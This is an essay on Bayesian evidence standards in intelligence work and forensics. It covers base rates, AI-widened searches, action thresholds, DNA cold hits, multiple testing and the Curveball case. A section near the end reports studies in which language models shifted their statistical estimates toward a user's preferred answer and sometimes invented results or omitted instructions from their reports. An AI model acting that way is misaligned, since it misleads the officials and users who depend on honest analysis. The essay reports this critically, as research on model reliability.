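The opposite mistake is the base-rate fallacy, in which people ignore how likely something was before the evidence came in. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a 99 per cent accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because healthy people are so numerous that the false positives among them far outnumber the real cases. Standard analytic methods don't necessarily prevent this mistake. In the analysis of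 competing hypotheses, perhaps the best-known structured technique, analysts tally the evidence for and against each hypothesis in a grid. The National Academies record the objection that this method gives no weight to how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with.

In 1967 the CIA tried Bayes' rule on the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis. For January 1962, the analysts set the odds at 10 to 1 against the Soviets sending strategic missiles to Cuba. Moscow had never sent such missiles to another country, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of more than 200 reports of missiles on the island. Evidence from the following months cut the odds to 3 to 1 against by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October.

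The evidence from those nine months therefore had a combined likelihood ratio of about 10. If the analysts had started at 100 to 1 against, they would have finished at 10 to 1 against. Zlotnick recognised that the starting odds would often dominate the result in intelligence work, because even a massive collection effort may cover only a few distinct subjects. The analysts in 1967 also knew the missiles had been there, which may have made the 1962 evidence look stronger to them than it would have at the time.

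### Widening the search

The base rate sets the starting odds in a search. Suppose an agency watches 1,000 sites near known missile bases, and 10 of them have launchers. Its software flags 90 per cent of the sites that have launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that don't. It will flag 9 sites with launchers and about 50 without, so its precision, the share of flagged sites that have launchers, is about 15 per cent.

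Bayes' rule gives the same result. The prior odds are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. Multiplying the two gives odds of 18 to 99, a probability of about 15 per cent.

The agency then runs the same software on 100,000 sites across the whole country, including the original 1,000. In total, 20 have launchers. The software flags 18 of those, twice as many as before, but it also flags 4,999 sites that have none. Precision falls to about 0.4 per cent, or one site with launchers in every 279 flags.

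If a strike requires a probability of at least 90 per cent, the odds must reach 9 to 1. Reaching those odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 × 99, or 891, in the pool of 1,000 sites, and 9 × 4,999, or about 45,000, in the pool of 100,000. The flag provides a factor of 18 in both cases, so the rest of the evidence has to provide a factor of about 50 in the smaller pool and about 2,500 in the larger one.

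Suppose the analyst also has an intercepted order sending a missile unit to the site, and that the agency would intercept such an order for half of all real launcher sites. In the smaller pool, the order is strong enough evidence only if similar orders turn up for no more than one in 100 of the sites without launchers. In the larger pool, the limit is one in 5,000. Both limits assume that no adversary has planted both the vehicles and the order.

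Making the software stricter would raise its precision but cause it to miss more threats. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this trade-off with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. If examiners set a lie-detector test to catch 80 per cent of the spies, 1,606 people fail it, including 8 spies. If they set it to avoid most false alarms, only 41 people fail and precision rises from 0.5 per cent to about 5 per cent, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The council assumed a more accurate test than the research on polygraphs supports, so the real trade-off would be worse.

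### The argument for stronger evidence

The launcher example suggests a general argument about AI and standards of evidence:

1. AI lets agencies search more widely, and real threats are rarer in the wider pool.
2. A flag from the wider search is no better at separating threats from harmless cases.
3. Acting on a false lead and missing a real one cost as much as before, so the threshold stays where it was.
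4. Each lead therefore needs stronger supporting evidence to reach the threshold.

The conclusion follows from Bayes' rule if the premises are true. Each of them is true some of the time.

### Do wider searches lower the base rate?

They usually do, because agencies tend to look first where they most expect to find something. Axelsson made a similar point about software that detects intrusions into computer networks. His hypothetical network had a million log records and two intrusions a day. If the software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more records, while intrusions were unlikely to increase at the same rate.

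But the base rate for a particular lead depends on what else the analyst knows about it. The original 1,000 sites still contain 10 launchers after the agency extends its search, so a flag on one of them still has about a 15 per cent chance of being correct. Of the 99,000 added sites, the software correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags about 4,950, so a flag on one of those has less than a 0.2 per cent chance of being correct. The overall figure of 0.4 per cent applies only if the analyst cannot tell which group a site came from. This is a practical reason to record each lead's provenance, because without it analysts cannot separate the stronger leads from the weaker ones.

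AI also doesn't have to widen the pool. In 2009 the agencies already held the father's warning about Abdulmutallab and a report on an unnamed associate of al-Aulaqi. Software that connected the two would have strengthened the evidence about one man without adding anyone else to the list. The argument probably applies least to using AI to re-read old files. But 1,000 files contain almost 500,000 possible pairs, and some will appear to match by chance.

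Finally, an agency may have been looking in the wrong places. If most of the launchers were far from the known bases, a wider search could raise the base rate.

### How much better would the software have to be?

To keep a precision of 15 per cent across 100,000 sites, the software would need a likelihood ratio of about 909 instead of 18. If it still caught 90 per cent of launchers, it would have to limit false alarms to about one harmless site in 1,000, a fiftieth of its former rate. Finding all 20 launchers at the former false-alarm rate would hardly help, because precision would still round to 0.4 per cent.

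A fiftyfold improvement would be hard to achieve. In an appendix on polygraph accuracy, the National Academies compared tests using an index on which 1 is perfect. When each test was set to catch half of the real cases, a test that scored 0.80 produced about three times as many false positives per real case as one that scored 0.90, and one that scored 0.70 produced about six times as many. Even an improvement that large, from 0.70 to 0.90, would offset only a small part of what the launcher search loses by expanding.

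A series of checks may close the gap more easily than one very good detector. A second program that used different information, such as radio signals, could examine only the flagged sites. Little public evidence shows how close agencies are to this.

Better software also makes a narrow search more useful. A program with 15 per cent precision over the whole country would reach about 90 per cent on the original 1,000 sites, where a flag alone would meet the threshold for a strike.

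### Inquiry, assertion and action

The consequences of destroying a convoy of fuel trucks don't depend on how many other sites an agency has searched, so for decisions about action it is reasonable to assume that the consequences stay the same. If anything, false alarms do more harm as they accumulate, because people stop responding to alarms. Axelsson cited research on power stations and other industrial plants that seemed to indicate that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

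AI may, however, greatly reduce the cost of taking a first look. The table applies the threshold formula to four steps someone might take about a site. The costs are illustrative, and the last two columns give the likelihood ratio the evidence must reach in each pool.

| Step | Cost of a false alarm : cost of a miss | Threshold | Ratio needed, 1,000 sites | Ratio needed, 100,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
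| An analyst opens the image | 1 : 999 | 0.1% | None | 5 |
| A commander moves aircraft out of range | 1 : 19 | 5% | 5 | 263 |
| An analyst states flatly that launchers are there | 4 : 1 | 80% | 396 | About 20,000 |
| An official orders a strike | 9 : 1 | 90% | 891 | About 45,000 |

A flag with a likelihood ratio of 18 justifies opening the image in either pool, but it justifies moving the aircraft only in the smaller pool. On its own, it never justifies the unqualified statement or the strike. The commander needs much less evidence to take a precaution than the analyst needs to make the statement. The Agranat Commission relied on the same distinction when it found that Israel's chief of staff should have called up some reserves before anyone could say that war was coming.

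If software can do the first look for a hundredth of the cost, the threshold for that step falls to about 0.001 per cent. That is below the base rate of even the larger pool, so it would be worth checking all 100,000 sites, whether or not the first program had flagged them. Cheap checking can therefore reverse the argument for requiring stronger evidence before an inquiry. Without such software, the agency would have a backlog. An analyst spending ten minutes on each flag could review those from the smaller pool in about ten hours, but would need about 21 working weeks for those from the larger pool.

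Even an easy check is useful only if its result could change what somebody does. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, formalised this idea for doctors with two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests only in between. The width of that middle range depends on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

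For example, suppose the analyst's conclusion that the vehicles in a flagged image are launchers has a likelihood ratio of 95. In the smaller pool, this raises the probability from 15 per cent to about 95 per cent, which is enough for a strike. In the larger pool, it raises the probability from 0.4 per cent to about 25 per cent. That is too low for a strike but enough to move the aircraft or order another satellite pass, so the review may still be worth doing.

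When agencies search for people instead of vehicles, a false lead burdens the person it flags as well as the agency, and cheaper computing doesn't reduce the burden on that person. The National Research Council advised that if security agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and not be a basis for action against an employee. It noted that doctors who screen for rare conditions with an imperfect test usually have a more accurate one to follow it. No such follow-up test exists for the polygraph.

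### Whether analysts should decide what is enough

If a threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, whoever sets it is making a value judgment. The philosopher Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid such judgments. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, so people should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

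Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments by reporting how probable a hypothesis is and leaving others to accept or reject it. He reasoned that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which itself requires a value judgment about how much evidence is enough.

Jeffrey (1956) defended the objection in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. In his example, a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus, and a doctor may want to give it to a child while a vet may want to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence could be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will be wrong for one of them. Choosing the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give the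 doctor and the vet the probability and let each decide.

He admitted that this view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and physics textbooks don't give a probability for each law. He considered Rudner's reply one of the strongest objections, but answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. This answer is not fully convincing, because a scientist still has to decide when to stop calculating and report a number. But the practical point about the child and the monkey still holds. Although a miscalculated probability can mislead both users, even a correct verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" suits only one of them.

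Officially, American intelligence analysts work much as Jeffrey recommended, reporting likelihoods without recommending policy. In the launcher case, an analyst who estimated a 25 per cent probability but kept quiet because the evidence was too weak for a strike would deprive the commander of a useful warning. Jeffrey's view also gives analysts a reason not to slant their estimates. If an analyst exaggerates a probability because a miss would be terrible, and the official then applies a low threshold for the same reason, they count the harm of a miss twice.

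Rudner's argument applies even more strongly to the software. If a program wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless sites, somebody chose or accepted that setting, and with it a balance between false alarms and misses. Officials receive no probability for the sites that the program doesn't flag, and they couldn't weigh the consequences of error separately for each of 5,017 flags. As the number of leads grows, the people who configure the tools make more of the value judgments and officials make fewer. Rudner thought that scientists could be objective only by being precise about such judgments, which here would mean recording who chose the setting and what errors they were prepared to accept.

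The official vocabulary also forces some choices. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revived Rudner's conclusion partly by considering the form in which advisers must report their results. An analyst who thinks the chance of an attack is about 55 per cent has to choose between "roughly even chance" and "likely". The evidence doesn't settle the choice, and an analyst who fears missing an attack more than raising a false alarm has a reason to pick "likely".

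Jeffrey's division of labour also requires officials to use the probabilities they are given. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes an attempt to provide officials with such probabilities. Lanir led a new research centre in Israel's foreign ministry, and Kahneman was a psychologist. They asked 19 people, including intelligence analysts and academics, how the outcome of peace talks with Egypt would affect the probability of 22 events, and summarised the answers in fewer than 2,000 words.

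The foreign minister and the ministry's director-general were largely indifferent to the numbers. When told that a failure of the talks would make war with Syria more likely, the director-general replied, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." Kahneman did not think a tenth of the harm of an all-out war was small, and the episode greatly reduced his faith in decision analysis. The minister found the report unusually helpful, however, because some of the judgments and arguments surprised him and made him think harder. The episode suggests that reporting a number is not enough if the reader has never considered what threshold to compare it with, though one report to one ministry half a century ago doesn't show that officials in general ignore probabilities.

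### The balance and the weight of evidence

A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. He used "weight" for the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight.

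Keynes illustrated the difference with two urns. One contains black and white balls in equal numbers. The proportions in the other are unknown, but each ball is as likely to be black as white. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the argument for that figure has more weight for the first urn. Similarly, an analyst might put a flagged site at 15 per cent using only the base rate and the flag. The analyst might then find an intercept that suggests launchers and a delivery record that suggests fuel trucks. If these cancel out, the probability is still 15 per cent, but the judgment has more weight.

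Analysts can easily neglect weight when threats are rare, because the base rate alone can make them nearly certain. Of the roughly 95,000 sites in the larger pool that the software did not flag, only 2 have launchers. Without having looked at a given one of these sites, an analyst can truthfully say that it almost certainly has no launchers.

Keynes was unsure whether weight mattered much in practice. He thought it plausible that people should consider it before acting, but struggled to find a clear example. It also seemed right to him to gather more evidence when little was known, but he could find no principle for when to stop. The work on thresholds gives a partial answer. Analysts can stop when no feasible check is likely to move the probability across the threshold, or when the harm from waiting would outweigh the benefit of the check.

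The nearest equivalent in intelligence is analytic confidence, which ICD 203 requires analysts to keep separate from likelihood. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that the term covers at least three different things. One is the reliability of the available evidence, or how far a judgment rests on facts about the case rather than the analyst's prior beliefs, which is close to Keynes's weight. Another is the range of reasonable opinion, or how much informed people could differ. A third is responsiveness to new information, or how much the analyst expects the judgment to change with further work.

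In standard decision theory, an official who must act at once should treat a 60 per cent probability the same way whether the evidence behind it is weak or strong. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that reliability still matters ethically and politically, because many people think governments shouldn't do harm without concrete justification. In 2007 CIA analysts were virtually sure that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but they could find no other parts of the programme. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, therefore gave President Bush the judgment with low confidence. Bush's policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike.

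The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95 per cent, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60 per cent. A gap like this affects the decision only if the threshold for action falls inside it. At a threshold of 50 per cent, both estimates support a raid, but at 80 per cent the president has to decide which estimate to trust. When President Obama asked about the difference, Morell explained that the Iraq estimate had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

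The same two cases show why responsiveness affects timing. The Syrian reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so the United States could keep watching it without losing much. Israel destroyed it later that year. Obama asked for more intelligence on the Abbottabad compound in the autumn of 2010. By the following spring the agencies had exhausted the feasible ways of getting it, and each delay gave the people there more time to notice the surveillance or leave. Obama ordered the raid although nobody had confirmed who was inside.

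Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested the distinctions on 223 national security professionals at the US National War College, who judged imaginary proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and restrictions on air travel. Each of the three elements of confidence independently affected their evaluations. Short written scenarios can't reproduce the pressures of a real decision, but the result suggests that officials would use the extra detail if analysts gave it to them.

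Faster tools most directly affect this last part of confidence, which is how much more work could change a judgment. When a search of the relevant files took a week, an analyst could reasonably report a judgment based on thin evidence and say that more work was unlikely to change it in time. If software can run the search in an hour, the same judgment is much more open to change, and the analyst should run the search before asserting anything if an hour's delay would do little harm.

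## What a match is worth after many searches

An agency that can search quickly will run many searches, and some will produce matches by chance. Suppose its software makes 10,000 searches for links between people and known plots, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a match where no link exists. Even if no real links exist, the agency should expect about 10 matches, and the chance of getting none is only about 1 in 22,000.

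If the software reports only the most striking of the ten matches, an analyst sees one match with an error rate of 1 in 1,000. That would be impressive from a single search, but it means very little as the best result of 10,000 searches, because a match like that was almost certain to turn up. Low base rates also weaken a lead, but an analyst can often estimate those, whereas the analyst here cannot tell how many searches produced the result.

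The number of attempts grows especially fast when software compares every record with every other. The Arizona Department of Public Safety searched a database of 65,000 DNA profiles for similar pairs and found 122 that matched at 9 of the 13 places on the genome that the profiles covered. But 65,000 people make about 2.1 billion pairs, so only about one pair in 17 million matched that closely.

### The dispute over DNA databases

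Police often test the DNA of someone they already suspect. When they have no suspect, they can search a database for a profile that matches a sample from the crime scene, and a match found this way is called a "cold hit". The strength of either kind of match depends on the match probability, the chance that a person who did not leave the sample would have the same profile. Statisticians and lawyers have argued since the 1990s about whether a cold hit is weaker evidence than a match to an existing suspect.

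The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the example of John Puckett, whose profile was the only one in a database of 338,000 to match traces from a 1972 rape. An expert witness testified that the profile should occur by chance in one Caucasian man in 1.1 million. The defence's DNA expert, Bicka Barlow, multiplied that figure by the size of the database and got a probability of roughly one in three that the search would produce a match by chance, which makes the match seem like no evidence.

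Barlow took the rule from the National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, a chapter in a 1996 report on DNA evidence. The committee behind the report compared a database search to tossing coins. If someone tosses 20 coins once and they all land heads, that is good evidence of bias, because fair coins would do it only about once in a million attempts. But anyone who repeats the experiment often enough will eventually get 20 heads from fair coins. In the same way, a chance match becomes more likely with every profile police examine, so the committee recommended multiplying the match probability by the number of profiles. A 1992 committee had wanted to keep the original match out of court and let prosecutors use only further tests at other places on the genome.

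Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, replied that a cold hit is slightly stronger evidence than an ordinary match. A court has to decide whether one particular defendant left the sample. If he didn't, his chance of matching is the same whether police tested him alone or along with 337,999 other people. Each person who doesn't match is ruled out, which makes the defendant a little more likely to be the source.

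They also applied the multiplication rule to an extreme case. Suppose the database held everyone on earth and exactly one person matched. Laboratory errors aside, that person must be the source. Yet the search was certain to find a match, so the rule would give that match no weight. The rule would also allow an odd defence tactic. After an ordinary DNA match, a lawyer could demand a search of the whole database and then argue that the failure to find anyone else had weakened the case.

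### One match, two questions

Suppose 10 million people could have left a sample, and all are equally likely to have done so. Police have profiles for 500,000 of them, the match probability is one in a million, and a search produces exactly one match.

If police had tested only this man, they would expect about 10 of the other 10 million people to match as well. He would be one of about 11 candidates, with a 9.1 per cent probability of being the right one. But the search also ruled out the other 499,999 people in the database. That leaves 9.5 million untested people, of whom about 9.5 would be expected to match, so his probability rises to 9.5 per cent. Balding and Donnelly are right that the search strengthens the case against him, though in this example only slightly.

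Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, accepted that dividing the strength of the evidence by the size of the database gives a correct likelihood ratio for whether anybody in the database left the sample, but said that courts don't ask that question. Let R be one divided by the match probability, D the number of other people in the database, and N the number of possible sources outside it. The likelihood ratio is R × (1 + D/N) for whether the matched man left the sample, and R / (D + 1) for whether anybody in the database did.

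| | Did this man leave the sample? | Did anyone in the database leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the search | 1 to 9,999,999 | 1 to 19 |
| Likelihood ratio | About 1,050,000 | 2 |
| Odds after the search | 1 to 9.5 | 1 to 9.5 |
| Probability after the search | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The final rows agree because, after the search, he is the only person in the database who could be the source. Combining the likelihood ratio from one column with the starting odds from the other is a dangerous mistake. A juror who only doubled the odds for a man who started as one of 10 million would dismiss him, while a juror who multiplied odds of 1 to 19 by a million would think him almost certainly guilty.

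Barlow calculated a third quantity, the chance that a search of this size would produce at least one match if nobody in the database had left the sample. In the example, multiplication gives an upper limit of 50 per cent, and the exact figure is about 39 per cent. A police force would want to know this chance before deciding how many searches to run, but it isn't the probability that a particular man is innocent.

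In *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* (2012), Biedermann, Vuille and Taroni described Balding and Donnelly's position as the prevalent and best-supported one, although some professional bodies still recommended otherwise. The position seems correct on the narrow point, but a juror who hears only "one in a million" may not realise that there is still a 90 per cent chance that somebody else left the sample.

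The starting odds also matter far more here than the point in dispute. If criminal records make each person in the database ten times as likely to be the source as someone outside it, the probability that the man is the source rises from 9.5 to about 51 per cent.

Balding and Donnelly did not claim that the whole case against a cold-hit suspect is as strong as usual. Police who start with a suspect generally have other evidence against him, while after a cold hit there may be no other evidence, or the suspect may have a good alibi. Donnelly and Friedman added that any evidence police find after the match may be less reliable, because a witness who learns of the match can be influenced by it.

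Modern DNA profiles are often distinctive enough that the number of profiles searched makes little practical difference to what a match is worth. According to *Developing criteria and data to determine best options*, a study of the markers used in the US national database, a search with all 13 standard markers is extremely unlikely to produce a chance match between unrelated people, even among 100 million profiles. Few patterns in an intelligence agency's files are nearly as distinctive.

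### When AI trawls files for suspects or plots

A DNA search starts from a known crime and a sample that somebody left. An AI search of an agency's files may also start from a known crime. If a car bomb has gone off and the system looks for the person who rented the car, each person it rules out makes the remaining candidate more likely to be the renter. But it can rule people out only if the culprit's file would have matched. Files have gaps, and a bomber who rented the car under a false name would look like everyone else who didn't match.

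A search for unknown plots is different because there may be nothing to find. Suppose an agency thinks there is an even chance that one of the 500,000 people in its files is planning an attack. Its software looks for a pattern of calls and purchases that a plotter's file would certainly contain, and that one innocent file in 100,000 contains by chance. Chance alone should produce about 5 matches, but the software finds exactly one.

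The single match gives the agency reason to worry slightly less that the files contain a plotter, but much more about the man who matched. If the files contained a plotter, the search should have produced about 6 matches, and a single match is five times as likely if they don't. The probability that they contain a plotter therefore falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. The probability that the man who matched is the plotter rises from one in a million to the same 17 per cent.

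Donnelly and Friedman used this kind of case to argue against the multiplication rule. An expert who reported only the likelihood ratio for the whole database would seem to tell the court that the match helps clear the defendant.

Some AI searches do need the correction, however. Suppose the software checks every file for 1,000 suspicious patterns, each of which appears in one innocent file in 10,000. Suppose also that a plotter's file shows just one of them, that each is equally likely, and that nobody predicted which it would be. The chance of seeing a particular pattern in a plotter's file is then 1 in 1,000, so the likelihood ratio for a match is 1/1,000 divided by 1/10,000, which is 10. An analyst who sees one match might instead give it a ratio of 10,000, but that assumes a plotter was certain to show that pattern. If the patterns are independent, nearly a tenth of innocent files, or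 about 47,600 of the 500,000, will match at least one.

So an analyst should divide by the number of patterns the software tried on the same person, but not by the number of other people it searched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar distinction that Balding draws. Multiple testing, which statisticians warn about, means testing the same hypothesis repeatedly, whereas a DNA search tests a separate hypothesis once for each person.

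A language model makes the correction harder to calculate. Scientists estimate how common a DNA profile is by sampling other people. A model can select a combination of events from a file and label it unusual in a single step, without anyone having listed the combinations it might have selected. The agency can still count how often the same combination appears in the files of people it has no reason to suspect. Face recognition raises a related problem, since software that returns the closest faces in a database will offer candidates even when the right person isn't there.

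### Choosing among analyses of the same data

Analysts also have to choose how to analyse a single set of data, including which cases to leave out, what to adjust for and how to define what they are measuring. Each choice may be reasonable and still change the answer. The apparent rise in activity at Iraqi chemical sites in 2002, for example, might have vanished if analysts had counted activity per image.

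A hundred analyses of the same data share most of their information and many of their errors, so they can't be treated as separate chances of a false match by multiplying by the number of attempts. It is better to check how much the answer changes when the analysis changes, which takes much less work with AI.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran the check on a large scale. They used three datasets, each with one hypothesis and a specified quantity to estimate:

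- whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players
- whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer
- whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely

Four language models analysed each dataset under five sets of instructions. One set was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false and one described it as true. The fourth told the model to search for the defensible analysis that most supported the hypothesis, and the fifth told it to maximise support by any means. Each AI analyst worked alone, chose its own methods and wrote a report with a verdict. A separate AI auditor then read the full transcript and rejected invalid work, such as reports with invented results. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

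The verdicts depended heavily on the instructions. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 points for programming. The auditor rejected 57 per cent of runs under the most extreme instructions and 23 per cent under the neutral ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in support but did not close it. In the television data, even runs that passed the audit differed on whether the effect was positive or negative.

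Intelligence analysts who rerun a model whenever they dislike its answer could get much the same result as if they had ordered it to find support by any means, an order few of them would give. If 30 per cent of runs support a hypothesis, someone who makes ten independent runs has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one that supports it. A reviewer may be unable to find any mistake in that run.

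Human teams disagree in the same way. The football data came from a 2018 project in which 20 of 29 research teams found significant evidence of bias. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI analysts one team's written method and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. Their estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests that its result did not depend on choices it had left unstated. An agency could test an important judgment this way before publishing it, although AI analysts may share blind spots that the test would miss.

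### Pressure toward a preferred answer

Nobody knows the true answers for the football or television data, so that experiment could not show which instructions led the models to wrong answers. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, avoided this problem by simulating five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. By the end, the merger had raised prices by 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and had no effect in three others, for an average increase of about 4.2 per cent. Because the increases were gradual, a sound but simpler analysis of the whole period would find an average of about 2 per cent.

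Allen and Peterson gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the neutral prompt, the user wanted "to determine whether" hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second, the user wanted "to show that" they do, and in the third, that they do not. Allen and Peterson repeated the runs and also used a copy of the data relabelled as shop revenues, collecting 2,160 responses in total.

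The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often changed their estimates the most under pressure from the user. When the user wanted to show that prices had not risen, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much lower estimates. An agency that picks its model by accuracy on neutral questions could therefore end up with one whose answers shift easily toward what the user wants.

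This result warrants caution. Allen and Peterson measured stability by how much a model's estimate changed, so a weak model that gives everyone the same wrong answer scores well. A model might also take "I want to show" as a request for advocacy. Allen and Peterson replied that a helpful assistant can present a case sympathetically without changing its numbers, which seems right when the user will treat those numbers as findings. Pressure also did not make every part of the work worse. Few models noticed that the price rises were gradual, and most of those that did were advanced models whose user wanted to show an increase.

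The results of the two experiments seem to differ on how much pressure it takes to sway a model. Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference between telling a model that a hypothesis was probably false and telling it the hypothesis was true, while Allen and Peterson got large shifts from a few words. This may be because models respond more to what a user wants than to what the user believes, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Both used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

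Allen and Peterson's suggested test is easy to apply. In the airfield case, an analyst could ask a model what the three vehicles are, then ask it to show that they are launchers, and then ask it to show that they are fuel trucks. If the conclusion changes with the request, the analyst should not rely on any of the three answers.

### What a reader needs to know

Someone who receives only the final match or analysis cannot make any of these corrections. An agency could follow ICD 203 and ICD 505 for the match it reports and still leave out the searches that found nothing.

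A reader weighing a machine-found pattern needs to know how many people, files or images the system searched and how often the pattern appears by chance. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of false matches. The reader should also know where the chance rate came from, because a model's description of a pattern as rare is not a measurement.

Whoever reports a match should also disclose how many hypotheses or patterns the system tried on each case, and whether these were fixed before the search. For an analysis, the equivalent is the number of versions run and the range of their answers. Bertran and colleagues argue that analysts should also publish their exact prompts, as they would code and data. In their most extreme prompts, they told the model to leave part of its instructions out of the report, so someone who read only the report might never have suspected that those instructions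 existed.

The reader needs to know which runs the agency discarded and why. Discarding runs with invented results makes the remaining ones more trustworthy, but they become misleading if the agency drops runs because it dislikes the results. The reader can't tell which happened unless the agency states its rule for discarding runs and how many it discarded. Software can log this automatically, which no one could expect of an analyst searching paper files.

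For the search with 1,000 patterns, the disclosure could be as short as this: "The system checked 500,000 files for 1,000 patterns that we chose in advance. We expected about 50,000 matches by chance and found 50,200. This report describes the match our analysts considered most serious." An official who read that would know to treat the match as a lead.

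## When several reports count as independent confirmation

An analyst with a doubtful lead usually looks for other reports that support it. Those reports help less if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that missile launchers have arrived at the airfield at 10 per cent. Then an allied intelligence service, a local newspaper and an informant each report launchers there, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the analyst can multiply the ratios to get 64, which raises the probability to about 88 per cent. But all three reports may come from one truck driver who saw the vehicles from the road. In that case the second and third reports add nothing, and the probability rises only to about 31 per cent.

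Even a small doubt about the sources' independence greatly weakens their combined evidence. Suppose each source would report launchers at 80 per cent of the airfields that have them and at 20 per cent of those that don't. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the three reports share an origin, the probability that launchers are present is about 69 per cent instead of 88. If the chance is one in two, the probability is about 41 per cent. At an airfield without launchers, three independent sources would all report them less than 1 per cent of the time, but three reports from a single origin would do so 20 per cent of the time. So when all three reports are wrong, a shared origin is the most likely explanation.

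### Independence and agreement

Sources are independent if their errors do not share a cause. For example, if a site has no launchers, learning that one source wrongly reported them there should not make it more likely that the others did too. Agreement alone doesn't show whether sources are independent. Three good sources will usually agree because all of them are right, and three informants who have never met will make the same mistake if they all see the same row of decoys.

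Sources can also be independent in one respect and not in another. If two people translate the same recorded interview, the second may catch the first one's mistakes, but a second translation doesn't help establish whether the speaker was lying.

### Curveball

*Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the report by Silberman and Robb's commission (2005), traces how the defector Curveball's claim about mobile biological laboratories reached the president and the United Nations. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) names several of the people and services involved.

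In November 1999 an Iraqi whom CBS News later identified as Rafid Ahmed Alwan arrived in Munich and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile units. The BND passed its interviews to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Because he spoke in English and Arabic and the BND wrote in German, American analysts read translations of translations. The BND would not let the Americans question him directly.

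The DIA's human intelligence branch did not investigate Curveball's background or motives. Its officials saw the branch as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether he was credible. The analysts could judge only his story. They found it detailed and technically plausible, but a well-informed liar could have told a story like that too.

Several people did question him:

- In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him. The officer noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the BND had said he spoke none.
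- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the mobile units used.
- In April 2002 a foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.
- In the autumn of 2002 Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, asked a BND representative for access to him. Drumheller's account is that the representative called Curveball a possible fabricator. The representative later denied this, according to the memoir of George Tenet, then the CIA's director.

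At a CIA meeting in December 2002, Drumheller's aide Margaret Henoch objected that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to a certain place, not that he knew of any weapons work there. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reporting was detailed, accurate and supported by another source, and the analyst prevailed. A memorandum written the next day listed further support, including the existence of facilities Curveball had described and a successful test of his design by US contractors. Neither point had a likelihood ratio much above 1, because someone inventing a weapons programme would probably set it in real buildings, and a working design shows only that such a laboratory is possible.

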